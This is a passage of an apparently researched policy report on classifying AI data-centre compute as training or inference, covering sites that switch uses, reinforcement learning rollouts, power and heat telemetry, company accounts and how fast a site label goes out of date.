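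The inference sites most likely to keep doing inference are those that serve customers in a particular region. Anthropic said that its agreement with Amazon includes additional inference in Asia and Europe, and that customers in fields such as finance and health care increasingly need computing in their own region. As long as those customers remain, Anthropic has a good reason to keep enough chips there to serve them, though it could still use some of the chips for other work at night.

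A site designed for both training and inference can't settle whether a facility's use is stable, because a shift in the balance between the two would be part of its intended use. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* describes the buildings at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, as having a single network meant for both.

The documented changes also vary in how much their sources disclosed:

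| Change | Timescale | Who disclosed it | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek lends serving nodes to research and training | Hours | The operator | 18% of peak nodes, on average |
| Anthropic schedules training around peak hours | Hours | One unnamed person | Not given |
| OpenAI borrows research computing for a launch | Days or weeks | The operator's chief executive | Not given |
| Anthropic reallocates computing among its uses | "Relatively short" | The operator's finance chief | Not given |
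| SpaceX moves training out of Colossus 1 | Under two years after opening | Musk | Not given |
| SpaceX leases Colossus 1 to Anthropic | Under two years after opening | Both companies | The whole site |

This sample is too small to estimate how often a typical cluster changes, and it almost certainly over-represents change. Suppose there were 500 large clusters and 25 of them changed their main use in a year. If journalists reported half of the changes but covered only one in a hundred of the clusters that didn't change, they would report on about 12 clusters that changed and 5 that didn't. About 70 percent of the published cases would then be changes, although only 5 percent of all the clusters had changed.

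Small daily changes, such as nightly switching, may be more common than the published cases suggest, even if changes to the main use of a whole site are rarer. Nightly switching gets no press coverage, and operators have no obligation to mention it. DeepSeek's figures are public only because the company chose to publish a technical description of its system.

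## Is reinforcement learning training or inference?

Reinforcement learning combines inference and weight updates in a single job. A cluster can run such a job for weeks and spend most of that time on inference, although its only purpose is to make a better model. By contrast, when DeepSeek uses its serving nodes for research and training at night, the machines stop one job and start another.

### One step of reinforcement learning

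A reinforcement learning run repeats a cycle, called a step, hundreds of times or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) divides a step into four phases. The model generates rollouts, a checker scores them, the trainer updates the weights, and the new weights go back to the machines that generate rollouts.

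In the first phase, the model receives a batch of tasks and makes several attempts, called rollouts, at each. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run by Prime Intellect, a company that develops open models. Each step used 256 tasks with 16 rollouts per task, or 4,096 in total. A rollout can be one long answer to a math problem, or a working session in which the model edits files, runs a program, reads the result and tries again.

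Scoring depends on the task. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one, and for code it can run tests. Where no automatic check exists, another model can act as judge. A common method called GRPO then compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that group, even though the chips still had to generate all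 16 attempts.

During the update, the trainer runs forward and backward passes over the rollouts and makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely. Many runs also pass the rollouts through a frozen earlier copy of the model, called the reference model, and penalize the new model for drifting too far from it.

Pretraining can use a fixed collection of text from start to finish, but reinforcement learning needs rollouts from the current model, or one close to it. Each update changes the model, so the generators have to load the new weights and write new rollouts.

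### Shared chips and separate chips

The simplest arrangement uses the same chips for every phase. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes early systems in which all the GPUs generate rollouts and then all switch to updating the model. The update can't begin until the longest rollout is finished. In one run monitored for that study, the first GPU to finish sat idle for about 76 percent of the generation phase. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical generation phase at 15 to 20 minutes for a leading 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. A hall organized this way would alternate between inference and training a few times an hour.

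The alternative is to give generation and updating separate chips, so that no chip has to switch between them. The INTELLECT-3 run used 60 nodes of eight Nvidia H200s in one cluster, with 16 nodes for updating and 44 for generating. The generating nodes ran vLLM, a standard program for serving models, with an added command for loading new weights. Each was a separate server that didn't need to communicate with the other generating nodes. Almost three quarters of the training cluster was therefore set up much like a small serving installation.

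Some systems fall between these two arrangements. *RollPacker* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reassigns idle GPUs from generation to training before the longest rollouts finish, so neighboring chips in the same job can be generating and training at the same time.

Separate groups of chips stay busy only if the generators keep working, with slightly old weights, while the trainer calculates the next update. Prime Intellect's generators loaded new weights in the middle of rollouts, so several versions of the model could write parts of one answer. The system discarded a rollout if more than eight versions had contributed to it. Each step took about 1,500 seconds with these mid-rollout updates and more than twice as long without them.

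Researchers disagree about how much old weights harm training. Gao and colleagues argue that old weights often reduce accuracy, and that many practitioners hesitate to use them for this reason. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned as well with delays of up to four steps as with none, but that model is too small to settle the question for frontier models. The question matters for site labels because generators can be far from the trainer only if training still works well with some delay.

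### How much of the time goes to generation

Several groups have measured how long generation takes. *SRT* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the smallest of the models whose size is known.

| Measurement | Model and hardware | Longest response allowed | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 32 billion parameters; 64 GPUs in one math run | 16,000 tokens | 91% for math, 84% for code |
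| He and colleagues | Same study | 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 billion parameters; 32 H800s | 16,000 tokens | 72% for math, 66% for code |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 and 32 billion parameters; H100s and AMD MI300Xs | 16,000 tokens | Up to 70% |
| Chang and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | – | 65%, average of four algorithms |
| Gholipour and colleagues | Production-style tasks | – | 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning |

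The limit on response length explains only part of this range, since three of the groups used the same limit of 16,000 tokens. Response lengths differed much more. In Gao and colleagues' runs, three quarters of responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens. In a run that He and colleagues studied, the average response grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps. Longer responses slow generation more than they slow the update, because the model has to generate tokens one at a time, while the trainer can process all the tokens in a finished response together.

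Uneven response lengths add waiting time. In one batch that Zhang and colleagues examined, 80 percent of responses ended within 3,000 tokens, while the longest 5 percent could run up to the limit. The chips that finished early sat idle, but that time still counted as generation.

Generation's share also depends on how long the other phases take. In Gao and colleagues' runs, scoring took 13 percent of the time for code and 5 percent for math, partly because checking code means running it. Chang and colleagues' timings imply that generation took 74 percent of a step with GRPO but 54 percent with DAPO, a related method.

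Better software can lower generation's share of the time without changing the job's purpose. Chang and colleagues reused pieces of earlier answers as drafts, which the model could check several tokens at a time. Judging from their timings, this reduced generation's average share from 65 percent to about half. If a cluster were labeled by the activity that took most of its time, a software upgrade like this could almost change the label from inference to training.

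Gao, He, Zhang and Chang were presenting ways to speed up generation, so they had some reason to choose workloads in which it was slow. Gholipour and colleagues' lower figures suggest that the highest shares aren't typical of all reinforcement learning, but generation was the longest phase in their runs too.

### Operations and chip time

Counting operations gives a very different result. For a model with $N$ active parameters, generating a rollout token takes $2N$ operations, passing it through a reference model of the same size takes another $2N$, and using it in an update takes $6N$. Generation is therefore 20 percent of the $10N$ total.

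The time a chip needs is the number of operations divided by its peak rate and its utilization. Generation usually has low utilization because memory speed limits it. Suppose generation reaches 5 percent utilization and everything else reaches 40 percent. Generation's share of chip time is then

$$\frac{2N/0.05}{2N/0.05 + 8N/0.40} = \frac{40N}{40N + 20N} \approx 67\%.$$

| Work on each rollout token | Operations | Assumed utilization | Share of operations | Share of chip time |
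|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generate it | $2N$ | 5% | 20% | 67% |
| Pass it through the reference model | $2N$ | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Use it in an update | $6N$ | 40% | 60% | 25% |

The assumed utilizations are plausible, though 40 percent is slightly high. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning as a whole and 15 to 35 percent for pretraining in its cost estimates. The example averages about 17 percent over the whole step. If the reference model and the update ran at 35 percent instead of 40, generation would take 64 percent of the chip time.

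Generation's own utilization matters far more. At 10 percent utilization, generation would take half of the chip time, and at 40 percent it would take 20 percent of the time, the same as its share of operations. Its utilization in this example would have to be about 1 percent, counting idle chips, for generation to take 91 percent of the time, as it did in He and colleagues' math runs.

Discarding rollouts raises generation's share of both operations and chip time. If the system discards half of the rollouts before the reference model and the trainer process them, it generates two tokens for each one it uses. Generation then takes 33 percent of operations and 80 percent of chip time.

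Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, use a similar count but leave out the reference model and include any separate model that scores the rollouts. In their formula,

$$F_{\text{rollout}} = c_{\text{fwd}}(N + R)\,T_{\text{rollout}}, \qquad F_{\text{update}} = c_{\text{bwd}}\,N f\,T_{\text{update}},$$

$R$ is the size of the scoring model, the two $T$s are numbers of tokens, and $c_{\text{fwd}}$ and $c_{\text{bwd}}$ are the operations per parameter in each kind of work. The factor $f$ is slightly above 0.85 because Wilhelm and Kao froze the original model and trained only small added sets of weights, which reduces the computation needed for each update.

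With constants of 2 and 6, equal numbers of tokens and no scoring model, the formula attributes about 72 percent of the operations to the update, matching the share in Wilhelm and Kao's best runs with simple rule-based scoring. When a 7-billion-parameter model scores the output of a 3-billion-parameter model, the update's share under the formula falls to about 43 percent, close to the reported 44 percent. Wilhelm and Kao caution that the share is lower because the scoring model uses part of the budget, not because the smaller model needs less learning. The smaller model's own generation accounts for only about 17 percent of the operations here.

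Generation's low utilization is partly an engineering problem. Federico Cassano of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, was interviewed on Sequoia Capital's podcast in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He called it a "myth" that reinforcement learning needs far more operations for inference than for training. Cassano blamed inefficient open-source software and said that, in theory, generation needs only a third as many chips as training. That ratio follows from the $2N$ and $6N$ operations per token if generation and training reach the same utilization.

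Actual systems are usually far from this ideal. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provided Cursor's inference, said in the same interview that conventionally a third of the chips do training and two thirds do inference. INTELLECT-3's split was more uneven, with 16 nodes for training and 44 for inference. If both groups were always busy and the trainer used every rollout, each inference node did only about an eighth as much arithmetic as each training node. Fireworks sells efficient inference, so its staff have a commercial reason to blame other people's software. Researchers in two groups (He et al. and Gao et al.) attribute much of the problem to limited memory speed, a constraint that software can work around but not remove.

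### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

The classification of rollouts matters more now because leading developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which was a small part of developing early language models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes progress from 2018 to 2023 mainly to larger pretraining runs and describes a later shift to large amounts of reinforcement learning on pretrained models.

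OpenAI is the clearest example. According to SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, the company used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and for 18 months its gains came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. SemiAnalysis doesn't give the number of operations for each stage. It reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so the company may now be expanding both pretraining and the later work.

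Cursor says it increased reinforcement learning more than 20-fold for Composer 1.5, its second coding model. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Cursor also wrote that it used more computing after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model. This evidence is weak because the claim is secondhand and the page gets the model's release date wrong. Even if the claim is correct, Cursor started from another developer's model, so its ratio may not resemble that of a company that does its own pretraining.

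The balance has not moved steadily toward reinforcement learning. For Composer 2, Cursor did more pretraining on an existing open model. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

Leading developers don't routinely publish how they split computing between stages. For example, Anthropic's upper limit of $10^{26}$ operations for most of its 2026 models doesn't separate them. Epoch AI describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin, and thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Developers may therefore have made large gains without increasing their computing at the same rate.

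Suppose a developer uses the same number of operations for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining runs at 40 percent utilization, and reinforcement learning runs as in the worked example above. Generation, which is inference, would then account for only 10 percent of the operations used to make the model but 47 percent of the chip time.

Epoch AI found that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development spending on computing at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest includes experiments, which can combine generation and updates in the same way.

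### Rollouts generated far from the trainer

Rollout generation is much easier to spread over distant sites than pretraining is, because generators don't need to communicate with each other while producing text. Each generator needs the current weights and a list of tasks, and it returns text and scores.

Prime Intellect split reinforcement learning across sites when it trained INTELLECT-2 in early 2025, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. A central cluster updated the weights, while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on their own machines. The system could use consumer GPUs as well as data-center chips, and contributors could join or leave during the run. All the chips for the later INTELLECT-3 run were in one cluster.

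At each step of INTELLECT-2, the trainer sent 62 gigabytes of weights to the volunteers' machines through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits per second. The machines sent back far less data: at four bytes per token, a full batch of 4,096 rollouts at the maximum length of about 32,000 tokens would be about half a gigabyte. The volunteers' machines and the trainer kept working during the transfers, and the system used rollouts generated with weights that were two steps old.

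Prime Intellect couldn't assume that volunteers had run the right model, so each volunteer's machine recorded a compact fingerprint of its internal calculations. A trusted machine then ran some of the finished text through the correct model and checked the calculations against the fingerprint. This was up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the model only had to process text that already existed.

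Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference used about 4.5 times as much computing as training in their main experiments, and elsewhere they round the ratio to four to one. By those figures, at least 80 percent of the computing for this training run took place on machines that did not update the model's weights.

The ratio is surprisingly high. If it measures the arithmetic the chips actually did, at $2N$ operations per token for generation and $6N$ for updating, the volunteers' machines would have generated more than 13 tokens for each one the trainer used. Discarded rollouts could explain some of this, since the system kept generating until it had enough tasks with both successful and failed attempts. If the ratio instead measures the machines' peak capacity, generation's low use of that capacity could explain much of the difference. Jaghouar and colleagues expect the inference share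 to grow as models attempt harder tasks, because fewer rollouts will be useful for training.

Cursor used the same method to train Composer 2, a commercial product. Cassano said that the company used one cluster for all the weight updates and generated rollouts on smaller clusters around the world, with four clusters in total. One reason was that very large single clusters are hard to find. Dzhulgakov said that the generators could also use cheaper networks and different types and generations of chips.

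Composer 2's weights take up about a terabyte, and each training step lasted roughly 5 to 15 minutes. Sending the whole model to another continent at every step would have been slow. Because an update changes only some of the weights, the system sent just the changes. Dzhulgakov said these could be about a twentieth the size of the full model. At that ratio and one step every ten minutes, each distant cluster would receive about 50 gigabytes per step, or 83 megabytes per second. In Scher and Thiergart's pretraining example, each group of chips shared about 131 gigabytes per second, roughly 1,600 times as much.

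Cursor also borrowed GPUs that were serving its previous model, Composer 1.5, when few people were using it. Dzhulgakov described the inference chips as one pool that can serve either real users or the simulated environments of reinforcement learning. This resembles DeepSeek's nightly lending, except that Cursor's borrowed chips kept generating text and never had to start updating weights. Only the model they ran and the recipient of the text changed.

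In a job like this, the cluster that updates the weights does training, and the distant clusters do inference. These labels can be technically accurate for each site but misrepresent the job as a whole, because the distant clusters are as necessary to the new model as the central one. At night, Hall B at the invented campus is in the same position as the distant clusters.

### Users' sessions as training data

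Companies can also use their customers' sessions for reinforcement learning, which makes serving and training overlap even more closely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al.) describes how Cursor does this. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users and records how they respond, such as whether they keep the model's edit or send a dissatisfied reply. It turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

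Cursor had already used the method for Tab, its model that suggests code as a programmer types. Cursor reports that it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate.

When a company uses customer sessions for reinforcement learning, one accelerator running one program serves a customer and produces training data at the same time. The company would have generated the text even if it had no plans to train on it, so the only extra computing is for turning the session into a reward, updating the weights and testing the result. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone could separate rollouts from customer traffic by checking who requested the text, but in this case customers requested all of it.

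Computing can even change purpose after it is finished. An operator may serve customers for a month, keep the records, and only then decide to train on some of them. The chips would have done the same work that month either way. With its five-hour cycle, Cursor plans to train from the start, but it still has to choose which sessions and signals to use.

Live sessions can't replace ordinary rollouts yet. Cassano said that the method is currently inefficient and leaves GPUs idle for long periods. A model also has to be good before people will use it, so a developer can't train one from scratch this way. Dzhulgakov added that a simulated task lets the model make 16 or 128 attempts, which gives a more precise signal than one attempt for one user. A failed simulation also wastes only some computing, while a failed live session annoys a customer. Cursor therefore uses live sessions to refine a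 model already trained with simulated reinforcement learning.

The gains so far have been modest. In a comparison on live traffic, users kept 2.28 percent more of the new version's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies. Cassano hopes the method will grow, but the company expects each cycle to take longer as models take on longer tasks and users respond less often.

### Classifying by purpose or by operation

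People who classify by purpose count rollouts as training. Their main argument is that rollouts in an ordinary run have no other use, and without them there would be nothing to score and no update. Gholipour and colleagues write that rollout generation is "not ordinary serving", even though it uses the same inference software. The update may have to wait for the slowest rollout, whereas one slow answer to a customer doesn't delay everyone else's. The generators also have to calculate nearly the same token probabilities as the trainer, because small differences can distort what the model learns.

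Pretraining provides another argument for counting rollouts as training. A third of its arithmetic is the forward pass, which counts as training rather than inference because it is part of an update. The same reasoning applies to a rollout, which is also part of an update.

The comparison is imperfect because a rollout is much easier to separate from the update than a forward pass in pretraining is. In pretraining, the backward pass follows almost immediately and needs the results of the forward pass. A rollout is finished text, which an operator can store, send to another country or throw away. Purpose is also hard to limit as a criterion, since using it alone would make testing new models and writing synthetic data count as training. Live sessions are even harder to classify because they have two purposes at once.

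Classifying chips by the operation they perform avoids questions about intentions. Chips that change a model's weights are training, and chips that only run the model are doing inference. This matches the technical definition and is a better guide to the equipment a site needs, since chips that only generate text can do without the large, fast network used for training. It also makes live sessions easy to classify, because serving a user is inference regardless of what happens to the text later.

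The weakness of this approach is that it can leave out much of a training run. In the worked example, generation and the reference model together take 40 percent of the operations and 75 percent of the chip time, and neither changes any weights. In INTELLECT-2, inference took at least 80 percent of the computing. An operator could also move generation to other sites and accurately call them inference sites, even if they were used only to help train one model. How much this matters for a legal limit depends on what the limit is meant to measure.

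Classifying by purpose works better for a whole job. An ordinary reinforcement learning run is a training run, and its rollouts are part of it wherever the chips are. For a group of chips, classifying by operation works better because it describes the work they are doing. The two classifications conflict only when someone needs one word for both the job and the machines. An operator could instead record the operation and the purpose separately, so that Hall B's work at 2 a.m. would count as inference done for training. For a live session, the operator might have to leave the purpose open until it decided whether to train on the text.

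## What can an outsider see, and how long does it stay true?

An operator can record what its chips are doing and why. Outsiders have to work from the facility's electricity use, the heat it gives off and its construction paperwork, and some can get more of this evidence than others. A utility has the meter readings and a regulator could demand them, but a research group like Epoch AI relies mostly on satellite images and permits.

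### Power and heat

Total power limits how many chips a site can run, and how power use varies over the day gives a rough idea of how busy they are. Idle chips draw much less than working ones, so a load that stays near its maximum day and night means the machines have constant work. That work could be pretraining, but it could equally be generating rollouts or synthetic text.

A load that rises in the morning and falls at night suggests inference. But DeepSeek lent nodes to research and training at night, so its metered power use would have dipped less than its customer traffic. A company with customers on several continents might have little daily dip even without such lending.

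Faster changes in power are more informative. In pretraining, all the chips on a job do heavy arithmetic together and then slow down together. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded a brief drop in power on one chip, and that drop becomes very large when tens of thousands of chips slow down at once. Meta reported in 2024 that training Llama 3.1 could make a data center's power jump by tens of megawatts. However, each training step in that run took about 6.2 seconds, and a typical commercial meter averages power over 15 minutes, or about 145 steps. An outsider would need a much faster sensor, probably at the substation.

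Operators also have reason to remove these swings, which strain the grid. Microsoft does this at its Fairwater site in Atlanta by giving the chips extra work during quiet moments, having them enforce their own power limits, and storing energy on site. A smooth load is therefore weak evidence that no training is happening.

Nearly all the electricity becomes heat, so measuring heat reveals much the same information as measuring power, but more slowly. Suppose a hall's cooling system holds 1,000 cubic meters of water, which takes about 4,200 megajoules to warm by one degree Celsius. If the chips' power falls by 20 megawatts for one second, the water is only 0.005 degrees cooler than it would have been. If the same drop lasts 15 minutes and the coolers keep working at the same rate, the difference is about four degrees. Heat measurements could therefore reveal a long pause but not the short,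 repeated power swings of a pretraining run.

Thermal images from the American satellites Landsat 8 and 9, which are free to the public, may show that a large building is running. But together the two satellites pass over most places every eight days, at about ten in the morning, so their routine daytime images can't show whether the building's load falls at night.

### How four kinds of job might look

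The table shows the pattern to expect from each kind of job if it were metered separately. The underlying measurements come from single chips or from the timing of particular jobs, so the patterns for a whole campus are inferences.

| Job | Over seconds | Over minutes and hours | Relevant measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Regular dips across all chips | Flat for weeks, apart from failures and restarts | Power dips on one H200 at each weight update |
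| Synchronous RL, in which all chips switch between generating and updating | Depends on the phase | Falls as rollouts finish, then rises for the update | Generation phases of 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-parameter model |
| Asynchronous RL, in which separate chips generate and update | Dips only in the updating group | Mostly flat | 16 of 60 nodes updating in the INTELLECT-3 run |
| Large-scale serving | Small and irregular | Rises and falls daily, unless other work fills the night | DeepSeek's average of 82 percent of peak nodes |

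Synchronous reinforcement learning should be the easiest to recognize. Its cycle is long enough to show clearly in readings taken every minute, although 15-minute averages would blur it. But the pattern comes partly from chips sitting idle until the longest rollouts finish, so operators who switch to asynchronous systems to avoid that idle time also remove it.

An asynchronous run is much harder to identify. If it had INTELLECT-3's proportions, only about a quarter of its nodes would show the dips of training. If the operator put the generating nodes at another site, that site would show a steady load day and night, with no dips. A company generating synthetic text in bulk would produce the same load, and a company serving customers around the world might too.

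These difficulties arise even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Scher and Thiergart judge that classifying chip activity from measures such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a government is trying to deceive inspectors. Access to code could make it easier, but an outsider with only a meter doesn't have that access.

### Several jobs on one meter

A campus meter records only the total power drawn by everything behind it. At the invented campus, each hall has 20,000 accelerators at 1.4 kilowatts each, or about 28 megawatts. Suppose Hall A draws 26 megawatts for pretraining, and Hall B averages 20 megawatts whether it is serving customers or generating rollouts. The meter reads about 46 megawatts both before and after Hall B switches between these workloads at ten at night.

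Adding jobs together also makes the fast swings less visible. If $k$ equal jobs vary independently, and each typically departs from its own average by a fraction $v$, their total typically departs from its average by

$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{k}}$$

When a single 100-megawatt job varies by 20 percent, the campus meter reading changes by 20 megawatts. If sixteen jobs share the same 100 megawatts and each varies by 20 percent, the reading typically changes by only 5 megawatts, because some jobs rise while others fall. A single very large pretraining run is therefore the job most likely to show up in a campus's meter readings.

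Smaller runs are easy to miss. A job on 10,000 accelerators draws about 14 megawatts, less than 5 percent of the load at a 300-megawatt campus. A change in the weather could alter the cooling load by a similar amount. At the rates used for Colossus 1, that job could perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 33 days.

A utility's meter may not record all the electricity a campus uses, because some campuses generate part of their own with gas turbines. An inspector would probably learn more from an ordinary meter on each hall, with turbine power included, than from a very precise one at the gate.

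### Permits, contracts and people

Public records show more about what a site can do than what it is doing. Building permits and grid applications show its planned size. Air-quality permits list generators and turbines, and a site with little backup power is more likely to have been designed for training. These records describe plans, sometimes years before the chips arrive, and few have to be updated when a tenant switches between training and inference.

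Contracts can identify a facility's tenant, as SpaceX's share filing did for Colossus 1, but they too can quickly go out of date. The terms SpaceX disclosed in May 2026 implied that Anthropic would pay about $45 billion over three years. By October, a series of deals with SpaceX had given Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of computing through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Someone relying on the May disclosure would have missed most of that computing, and neither figure shows how much of it is for training.

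People who work at a site often know whether it is used for training or inference. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and could verify many kinds of claim. An engineer could quickly explain what a year of power readings leaves unclear, but the explanation would be reliable only for the period the engineer worked there.

### What company accounts add

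Accounts come closer to measuring use, because companies often separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research. A recent example is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third, under $3 billion, went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

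Epoch AI has made similar estimates for three developers in 2025. The last column is inference's share of the two kinds of computing combined.

| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference computing | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

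The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their IPO filings. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures "somewhat speculative" because they rely on press reports of the company's projections. It took a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue and treated the other 60 percent, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. If some of that money paid for other things, such as customer support, the inference share would be lower. The apparent fall in Anthropic's inference share, from 40 percent in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026, may therefore be partly or wholly a difference in accounting.

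"Inference" in these estimates means roughly serving, so the inference done for rollouts, synthetic data and tests of new models counts as research and development. Suppose a company spends 30 percent of its computing budget on serving and 70 percent on research and development, and a fraction $x$ of the research money pays for chips that are running models without changing weights. Inference's share of the whole budget is then

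$$0.3 + 0.7x$$

which exceeds one half once $x$ is above about 29 percent. In the earlier example of a developer that splits its operations equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, generating rollouts took 47 percent of the chip time. At that rate, inference would account for about 63 percent of the budget of a company whose accounts show mostly research.

Anthropic has published a more detailed breakdown for one week. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate computing. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research and development computing from July 13 to 20, 2026, and safety work about 6 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither category separates training from inference.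 An AI agent that writes code is doing inference, but the experiment it then starts may train a model.

Spending is also an imperfect measure of chip use, because prices differ. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion computing bill for the third quarter came from short-term commitments (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The company says this computing costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If a company's serving chips all cost 50 percent more than its other chips, a 30 percent share of spending on serving would represent only 22 percent of the chips.

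The bigger limitation for labeling a site is that all these splits describe a whole fleet. A company with ten equal sites and a serving share of 30 percent would have the same accounts whether it served customers from three sites and did research at the other seven, or divided every site in those proportions. The second arrangement is quite possible at Anthropic because its software for assigning work also spans several cloud providers, according to Forlini.

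Financial accounts also lag behind changes in a company's computing fleet. Anthropic's computing bill was larger in the third quarter than in the whole first half, so the first-half figures were already missing later spending by the time investors could read them.

### How fast an old label goes wrong

A simple calculation shows how the age of an observation affects its reliability. Suppose every site has one of two main uses, training or inference, and an observer identifies the current use correctly 90 percent of the time. Each month, the site has a fixed chance $s$ of switching to the other use. If the label has a probability $q$ of being right this month, it can be right next month in two ways. Either it was right and the site didn't switch, or it was wrong and the site switched:

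$$q_{\text{next}} = q(1-s) + (1-q)s$$

Each month, the label's advantage over a coin toss therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-2s$. After $n$ months, the probability that it is right is

$$q_n = 0.5 + 0.4\,(1-2s)^n$$

| Age of the label | 1% monthly chance of switching | 5% monthly chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| New | 90% | 90% |
| 3 months | 88% | 79% |
| 6 months | 85% | 71% |
| 12 months | 81% | 61% |
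| 24 months | 75% | 53% |

A 1 percent monthly chance of switching means one switch about every eight years on average, and a 5 percent chance means one about every 20 months. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and real rates could lie well outside this range. Colossus 1 moved from mainly training to probably mainly serving less than two years after it opened, which would fit the faster rate, but it is a single case that became famous because it changed.

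The calculation treats switches in both directions as equally likely, which is probably wrong because converting a training site to inference is easier than the reverse. Suppose a training site has a 4 percent chance each month of becoming an inference site, and an inference site has a 1 percent chance of becoming a training site. If labels are again 90 percent likely to be right at the start, a training label would be about 58 percent likely to be right after a year, and an inference label about 85 percent. An outsider would then need to recheck training sites more often than inference sites.

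A fixed monthly chance is also unrealistic. Switches are probably more likely when a new generation of chips arrives or a lease ends, and an observer who knew those dates could time a second look around them. The calculation doesn't fit at all for a hall that serves by day and trains by night. Such a hall may keep the same routine for years, so a description such as "two thirds serving" could stay true much longer than the label "training" or "inference".

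### One survey or repeated observation

If sites switch quickly, surveying them more often helps more than surveying them more accurately. At the 5 percent rate, labels from an error-free survey would be 64 percent correct after a year, compared with 61 percent for the ordinary survey. Repeating the ordinary survey every three months would raise its average accuracy over the year from 74 to 86 percent. At the 1 percent rate, the average would rise only from 86 to 89 percent, which may not justify the cost.

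Earlier observations remain useful when a new one arrives. At the 5 percent rate, a three-month-old label is right 79 percent of the time. If a new reading agrees with it, they are right about 97 percent of the time, but if the two disagree, the new one is right only about 70 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to look again before concluding that the site has changed. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is as doubtful here as for repeated telemetry readings.

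Repeated surveys also have to find new sites. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. If a company's spending quadruples in a year while its old sites cost the same, a year-old survey covers only a quarter of its current spending. Even at the 1 percent switching rate, the survey's labels would be correct for about 20 percent of that spending.

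Quarterly visits can miss an important change in how a site is used, even if each visit's reading is correct. A site the size of Colossus 1 could stop serving, perform $10^{26}$ operations in about 15 days and return to serving before the next visit. A continuous power record might at least show that something unusual happened during that time.

Repeated observation is also the only way to learn how often sites really switch, but it takes many sites. An observer who is right 90 percent of the time will sometimes contradict an earlier reading by mistake. If that observer surveyed 1,000 sites twice, a month apart, and none had changed, about 180 would still appear to have switched. If 5 percent had changed, about 212 would appear to have switched. Telling these two cases apart requires knowing the observer's error rate quite precisely, which means checking some of the labels against operators'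 own records.

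## Which rules need to know what a site is used for?

If operators often switch sites between training and inference, a year-old label of a site's use may be little better than a guess. That would make a rule based on the label unworkable, but most rules on AI computing depend on other facts, such as a cluster's size, the total computation used to train a model, or a customer's intentions.

### Reporting large clusters

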